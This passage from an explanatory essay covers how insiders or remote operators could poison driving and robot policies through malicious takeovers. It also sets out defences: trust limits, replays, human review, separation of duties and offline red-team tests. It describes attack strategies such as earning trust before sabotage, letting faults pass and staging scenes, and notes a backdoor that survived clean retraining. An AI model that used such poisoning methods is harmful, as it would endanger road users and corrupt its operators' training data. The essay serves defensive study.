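Extra accounts are expensive for private drivers, but someone who stole the passwords of remote operators might get five established accounts with their accumulated trust. Members of a household may also share one account. A company could check who is at the controls before applying a trust weight, for example with a login at the start of each shift or a camera in the cabin. Private drivers would have good reason to object to the camera. Neither check would help if the attacker were the account's owner.

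### Trust that grows slowly

A long record of good work is evidence about an operator, but it doesn't guarantee good behavior in the future. A current worker with a grudge like the former Waymo driver's could earn trust by making excellent corrections for months before sabotaging the data. An insider might not even need to earn trust. An employee who can edit the trust scores or the vetted set can make the system give sabotaged data more weight. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that an insider could poison FLTrust's vetted set, and they suggest keeping the set small enough for the company to collect and label itself. That reduces the number of people who need access to it, but the company still has to trust those people.

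Many systems that rate their users have similar problems. In *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, Christiano (2016) observes that such systems often depend on secret algorithms or on avoiding high-stakes applications. He proposes a protocol in which the harm from each malicious or incompetent user grows more slowly than the number of interactions. That would be valuable in a marketplace, where people can absorb a few bad transactions, but it is less reassuring when the first bad interaction could injure someone.

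Resnick and Sami (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe a method that makes people earn their influence. Their Influence Limiter was designed for websites that recommend films or products. When a user later rates a recommended item, the system works out whether each earlier rating had made its prediction better or worse. It then restricts every rater so that

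harm from the next rating ≤ total net help so far + c/n

where n is the number of fake accounts the designers want to withstand and c is the total harm they are willing to accept from all of them together. With c = 1 and n = 100, a new account could do at most 0.01 units of harm. An account that had already provided 2 units of help could do at most 2.01.

The rule works without assuming how many raters are honest, and it gives people who want influence a reason to rate honestly. But it limits only net harm, so an attacker can build up trust through good work and then use it for sabotage. Someone who had helped the car at hundreds of ordinary junctions could use all that trust at the bend. The net harm would still be within Resnick and Sami's limit because the earlier help would roughly balance the harm, but that help would have gone to other people, not the road worker.

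Resnick and Sami prove that a system that withstands fake accounts must discard some useful information from every honest rater, because at first it can't distinguish an informed person from someone who is guessing. The amount grows with the logarithm of n/c, where n is the number of fake accounts and c is the most damage they can do. If an attacker could create unlimited accounts, the system would have to discard everything that honest people contribute.

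A robot company could lose useful data by discarding newcomers' corrections. By the end of the mug-hanging experiment in *I3L*, 40% to 55% of each operator's 75 runs had needed no takeover, so even the least experienced operator appears to have supplied useful corrections. Giving that operator almost no influence would have slowed the robot's learning. Calibration could shorten the wait for trust by letting new operators show their skill early, but it would also shorten the wait for a patient saboteur.

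If the system kept a separate trust score for each kind of situation, then for example a driver's record on motorways would give them no extra influence over how the car treats road workers. Capping the score would limit the damage a highly trusted driver could do with a single malicious takeover or correction. If scores also grew slowly, a driver who opened a new account would need a long time to regain that trust.

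The same rules would leave the company with very little trusted data about rare situations. If a driver needed 20 confirmed corrections at hand-held stop signs to earn full influence there, and had reason to make one every two months, it would take more than three years. Someone would also have to confirm each correction, because the car has no equivalent of the website user who later rates the film. At a bend where only six people have taken over, probably none of them would have earned much influence, and the company would have to rely on its vetted examples.

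## What can be checked before the learner copies an intervention?

A company could keep a correction out of the training data until someone has examined it, instead of adding it right away with an adjusted weight. The car would still have to obey the driver immediately, because a delay to check the driver's motives could kill someone, but learning from the takeover can wait for days. In the meantime, the company can treat the takeover as a report that something may have gone wrong, and work out separately what the car should have done.

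*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar procedure, which doesn't require the software to copy the operator. For every disengagement, meaning any switch out of automated driving, Waymo simulates what the car would have done without it. If the simulation reveals a weakness, engineers use it to develop and test a change to the software. Waymo also adds the scene to a library for testing later versions.

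Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system that goes further. An AI "critic" looks for poor driving in the company's driverless trips, and Waymo generates better behaviour for those moments, trains on it and tests the result in simulation before release. Such a system would not learn to imitate a false correction, and the critic might flag a fault that a supervisor had deliberately let pass. But Waymo built it to improve driving, and neither document discusses sabotage. The system also shifts influence over training from the operator to the people who control the critic and the simulator.

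A company without such a system would still need human corrections as examples, but it could check them first. That requires detailed records. *Physical AI* recommends keeping the action the policy proposed, the action the machine carried out, what triggered the takeover, and how it ended. The survey also separates protective withdrawals from demonstrations of how to recover. For example, a worker who pulls a robot arm away from someone's hand shows that the arm should stop, but not how to fold the box.

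### Looking for broken rules

The easiest check is a program that looks for broken rules. *RoG-DAgger* (2026), a method for training driving policies in the CARLA simulator, counts collisions, red-light violations, stop-sign violations and lane departures as infractions. *TakeAD* notes that a simulator's infraction logs could also replace its manual inspection of the expert. Both methods benefit from a simulator that tracks where every car is. On a real road, the program would depend on the car's own perception, which sometimes missed the vehicle ahead in Wang and Zhou's clips.

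At the stop sign past the bend, this check would catch the driver who rolls past the road worker only if the program recognised a hand-held sign. It would miss needless braking under a bridge, because that is not one of the four infractions. It would also flag many honest people, since roughly a fifth of the interventions in the Porsche study took the car over the speed limit. A broken rule is therefore a good reason to hold a correction back from training, but it is poor evidence of malice. Robot arms have no traffic code, so their makers would have to set their own limits on force and speed and define forbidden areas.

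### Replaying the scene without the takeover

A replay can show what the policy would have done if the driver had left it alone. Waymo's version, as Schwall and colleagues describe it, works like this:

1. Give the driving software the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, along with the recorded sensor data, and simulate the next few seconds.
2. Check whether the simulated car overlaps with the recorded position of any other road user.
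3. If it does, replace that road user's recorded movement with a model of how a person would brake or swerve, and check again for contact.

More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact. The replays predicted 29 contacts over 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators in 2019. A replay without a crash is weak evidence against an operator, because almost every honest takeover would look the same. Comparing what the car would have done with what the driver did is more useful. At the bend, the replay would show the car stopping for the road worker, while the log shows the driver rolling past.

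The third step is necessary because the other road users in the log were responding to what the driver did. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that slows for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The operator decides that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and resumes the original speed, so the driver behind doesn't need to slow down. If the policy slows down in the replay but the car behind repeats its recorded movement, the replay may show a rear-end collision.

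A saboteur who overrides correct braking would create the same illusion. Suppose a second car is following 20 metres behind at the bend, both cars are travelling at 54 km/h, and the policy would have braked at 4 m/s². The result of the replay depends on the car behind:

| Simulated behaviour of the car behind | Result |
|---|---|
| Repeats its recorded movement at a steady speed | Hits the braking car after 3.2 seconds |
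| Brakes equally hard after 1 second | Stops 5 metres short |
| Brakes equally hard after 1.5 seconds | Hits the stopped car at about 16 km/h |

A half-second difference in the assumed reaction time determines whether the policy's braking looks safe or dangerous. If the braking looks dangerous, the malicious takeover looks like an attempt to prevent a crash.

This problem is common. In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reconstructed real driving scenes and tested four driving policies in them. They ran each test twice, once with the other vehicles repeating their recorded movements and once with those vehicles reacting. Over 656 pairs of runs, collisions that were not the policy's fault fell from 195 to 9 when the other vehicles could react. Nearly all of the 195 were rear-end collisions. Collisions that were the policy's fault rose from 113 to 139, but the change was not statistically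 significant.

When Li and colleagues replaced their reactive traffic with a few simple car-following vehicles, about half the runs changed from a collision to no collision or the reverse. The replacement also changed the amount of traffic, so differences in how the vehicles react may account for only some of those changes. Li and colleagues haven't tested whether their reactive traffic matches real driving.

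More realistic traffic doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *ReactSim-Bench* (2026), some models that imitated recorded traffic more closely reacted less safely when the tested car did something new. *RECAST* (2026) found that the same driving policy had different outcomes depending on how the simulator drew other vehicles.

No recording shows how people would have reacted to something the car never did, so *ReactDrive* (2026) asked people to compare simulated reactions without knowing which system had produced them. The participants preferred ReactDrive's reactions in 96% of 623 comparisons. This is good evidence that the reactions looked plausible, but it can't establish that real drivers would have reacted that way.

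The scoring can also favour a saboteur. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) points out that some common measures compare a car's path with the human's recorded one and penalise any departure from it, however well the car drives. In a replay of a malicious takeover, such a measure would score the car by how closely it followed the saboteur's path.

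A company could run each replay with several traffic models and reaction times, and send the case to a person if the results conflicted. That would take more computing time, but it would be much cheaper than having people review every takeover. For some tasks, robot makers can more simply put things back as they were, such as a half-folded box, and let the policy try again.

Replaying takeovers to measure safety and find faults is a documented practice at Waymo. Schwall and colleagues call the results "informative, but not definitive". Using replays to look for malicious takeovers is still a proposal.

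### Asking a second operator

Another proposal is to ask other operators what they would do in the same scene. They would watch the recording up to the moment of the takeover, without the first operator's name, action or stated reason, and then choose an action or continue the drive in a simulator. If four out of five brake for the road worker, the company shouldn't train on the recording of the driver who rolled past.

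The review should also include randomly chosen stretches in which nobody took over. Otherwise, reviewers could never detect that an operator had deliberately let a fault pass. Including these stretches would also keep reviewers from assuming that every recording has something wrong in it.

The main limit on human review is people's time. If five reviewers each spent two minutes on every one of the 11,162 takeovers that Ren and her co-authors kept, the review would take about 1,860 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for one person. A company with a million drivers would have to review only some takeovers, which is another reason to start with places where few people have taken over.

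Reviewers can't feel the resistance of a jammed gear, and they may share the first operator's bad habits, especially if the same person trained them all. Continuing the drive in a simulator would again raise the problem of predicting how other road users would react.

A second operator would also agree with an honest driver's response to a staged situation, such as the former Waymo driver's brake-checking. To notice the staging, the company would have to look for patterns across takeovers, such as the same car repeatedly appearing in front of its vehicles.

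### Comparing the reason with the recording

If the operator gave a reason for the takeover, a program can check whether that reason fits the recording. The reason needs explaining if, for example, a driver taps "Navigation" when the car was on the planned route, or "Critical" after pressing the accelerator on an empty road.

The recording usually shows which control the driver used first. Wang and Zhou examined 308 takeovers that happened within three seconds of the car starting to close in on the vehicle ahead. Drivers began with the brake in 209 of them, the steering wheel in 18 and the accelerator in 15. In another 54, the only input came more than two seconds before the assistance switched off, and 12 had no recorded input. A program would therefore have little to compare with the driver's reason in about a fifth of these cases.

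This check takes little effort, but a saboteur can choose a reason that fits, such as "Preference" for rolling past the road worker. The company could limit the harm by letting preferences change only the settings of that driver's own car. Because some honest drivers tap answers at random, a mismatch should lead only to further checks.

The four checks work better together, but some attacks would pass most of them. These are inferences from how the checks work:

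| Malicious intervention | Broken rules | Replay | Second operator | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling past the road worker | Catches it if the program recognises the sign | Shows that the car would have stopped | Would probably brake | May not fit |
| Interrupting good braking, then stopping smoothly | Misses it | Shows that the takeover was unnecessary | Would also stop | Probably fits |
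| Letting a fault pass | Misses it unless the program checks all driving | Does not run without a takeover | Catches it if the sample includes that stretch | None given |
| Staging a scene for an honest operator | Misses it | Shows a real need to brake | Agrees with the operator | Fits |

### Accepting part of a recording

*Divide and Repair* (Dasgupta, 2023) proposes a way to reject the bad parts of a recording and keep the rest. In an earlier NATO publication, Dasgupta, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, presented a method that models the learner and the demonstrator as players in a game.

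*Divide and Repair* describes other research that treats demonstrators as open opponents in a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In those experiments, demonstrators taught simulated robot figures to lose their balance instead of walking or kicking a ball. Dasgupta considers it more realistic that the demonstrator is a hidden opponent who secretly alters some recordings, so the learner has to decide what to accept without knowing which ones were altered.

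The method divides each demonstration into equal parts and compares each part with demonstrations that are known to be good. One measure is how far the situations and actions overlap. Another, the Fréchet distance, is the largest gap between the two paths when their points are matched in order as closely as possible. A classifier trained on examples of good and bad demonstrations uses both measures to accept or reject the part. The method then makes an exception, so that a part is accepted if

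classifier accepts it, or (reward of this part / reward of the good part) > 1 − ε

where ε is the loss of reward that the engineers will tolerate. The exception is there to save good but unusual demonstrations. Dasgupta proves that a worse policy produces different behaviour, but different behaviour doesn't have to be worse.

Dasgupta tested the new method on a computer game about landing a spacecraft. A trained program supplied recordings of 1,000 good landings. Dasgupta altered 30%, 60% or 90% of the recordings, and changed 30%, 60% or 90% of the actions within each altered recording. The changes came at the beginning, middle or end, or at moments chosen with knowledge of the reward, which made 36 poisoned datasets. Altering 30% of the recordings barely affected ordinary imitation learning, but altering more caused large losses. Dasgupta reports that the new method identified the altered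 parts and prevented the losses.

These attacks are much cruder than three seconds of sabotage in ten minutes of good driving. The method also requires the company to have a set of good demonstrations and a reward that measures what the company wants. At the bend, a reward for making progress without collisions would be higher for rolling past the road worker than for stopping. The exception would then admit the malicious correction even if the classifier had rejected it.

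Thinking of the problem as a game also helps to decide how many corrections to examine. In an invented example, a saboteur gains G if a false correction gets into training and loses L if the company catches it. The company examines a share p of corrections, and each examination catches sabotage with probability d. The attack is a bad bet for the saboteur when

p × d > G / (G + L)

Suppose an examination detects sabotage half the time. If an employee who is caught would lose nine times what they would gain by succeeding, the company needs to examine just over 20% of corrections to deter them. A private driver who would lose only as much as they stood to gain would break even on average, even if the company examined every correction. Random checks may therefore deter employees better than private drivers, provided that the employees know about them.

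### Separating the people

Banks don't let people approve their own payments, and computer security uses the same principle, called separation of duties. Under this principle, operators couldn't approve their own corrections or mark their own runs as successes or failures. Changing a label from "robot" to "intervention" would need a second person's approval and leave a permanent record. These rules would make the insider attacks described earlier harder, though two people could still collude, and a small team may not have enough staff to divide the work.

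Sinha and colleagues argue that safety has to start with the design of data collection. They call it an open question whether, and how best, to remove or modify questionable data. Separation of duties avoids part of that question because it restricts who can change the data, which doesn't require deciding which samples are bad.

Standard advice on insider threats is to give people only the access they need, record what they do with it, and remove it when they leave. But removing access doesn't undo what the policy has already learned from a person. A further proposal is that when an operator leaves after a dispute, the company could review their recent corrections, starting with rare situations where they supplied most of the data.

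If the review found sabotage, deleting the recordings would not be enough, because the current policy would already have learned from them. In the screw-sorting experiments, extra training on clean data failed to remove the backdoor. The safest response would be to go back to a version from before the first bad recording and retrain it without any data from the operator responsible. The company could do this only if it had kept the old version and a record of which operator made each recording.

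Some governments now regulate who may drive remotely. The Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* (2025), Germany's ordinance on remote driving, requires a remote driver to:

- have an employment relationship with the vehicle's registered keeper
- be at least 21 and have held the relevant licence for three years without a break
- complete training that covers taking and returning control, transmission delays and logging in
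- meet the health standards for drivers who carry passengers
- be physically in Germany while driving.

According to CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*, the remote-driving ordinance took effect on 1 December 2025 and will last for five years. People with more than three points on their driving record are automatically unsuitable as remote drivers. The company must name its remote drivers when it applies for permission to operate in an area.

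California updated its rules for autonomous vehicles on April 28, 2026 (California State Assembly, 2026). California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists licensing, permit and training requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants.

These qualifications make it easier to trace a correction to a trained, identifiable person, which is necessary for trust weights and reviews. They protect much less against a qualified driver with a grudge. California's reporting rules might be more useful for detecting the effects of poisoning, because they cover hard braking. If a poisoned update made cars brake under bridges, the reported figures could show the increase, although they might not reveal a fault at a single bend.

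### Planting bad interventions on purpose

A company doesn't have to wait for an attack to find out how exposed it is. It could make an offline copy of its training pipeline, with no connection to its vehicles, and add bad interventions of its own. The poisoning experiments described earlier did this with demonstrations on a small scale. Doing it with takeovers in a company's full pipeline is a proposal, and it could work as follows:

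1. Choose a specific fault, such as failing to brake for a hand-held stop sign.
2. Have people produce the false takeovers with ordinary controls in a simulator or on a closed track. Record which ones are false in a separate file that the filters can't use.
3. Train one policy on the original data, one with the false takeovers added, and one with the same number of honest takeovers added in the same situation.
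4. Repeat the poisoned training with each defence switched on, such as a cap on each operator, trust weights or the checks above.
5. Test every policy in the chosen situation and in ordinary driving, with several models of how other road users react.

Comparing the poisoned policy with the one trained on extra honest takeovers separates the effect of bad data from the effect of more data. The test also needs enough runs. If the clean policy fails to stop in 2% of runs and the poisoned one in 10%, then 20 runs of each would produce about two failures with the poisoned policy and probably none with the clean one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 200 runs of each, the company could expect about 20 failures with the poisoned policy and 4 with the clean one. It should also train each policy several times, because two training runs on the same data can give different results.

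The most useful result would be the smallest number of false samples that causes the fault. If 25 are enough, a single takeover could poison the policy. The company could compare defences by how far they raise that number and how many honest corrections they discard. It should repeat the test with takeovers withheld, since some methods assume the operator approves when they don't intervene.

The chosen situation needs its own test because a good average can hide a dangerous fault, as at the bend. For the same reason, Waymo judges individual events as well as overall rates before it releases software (Favaro, Victor and colleagues, *Interpreting Safety Outcomes*, 2023).

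An offline test can measure only the attacks its designers think of, and a policy that resists 25 false samples at one stop sign may fail at another. The test also creates a risk, because someone could copy the planted recordings into the real training data by mistake and poison the policy used by the company's fleet. The company should therefore store the recordings separately and delete them after the test.
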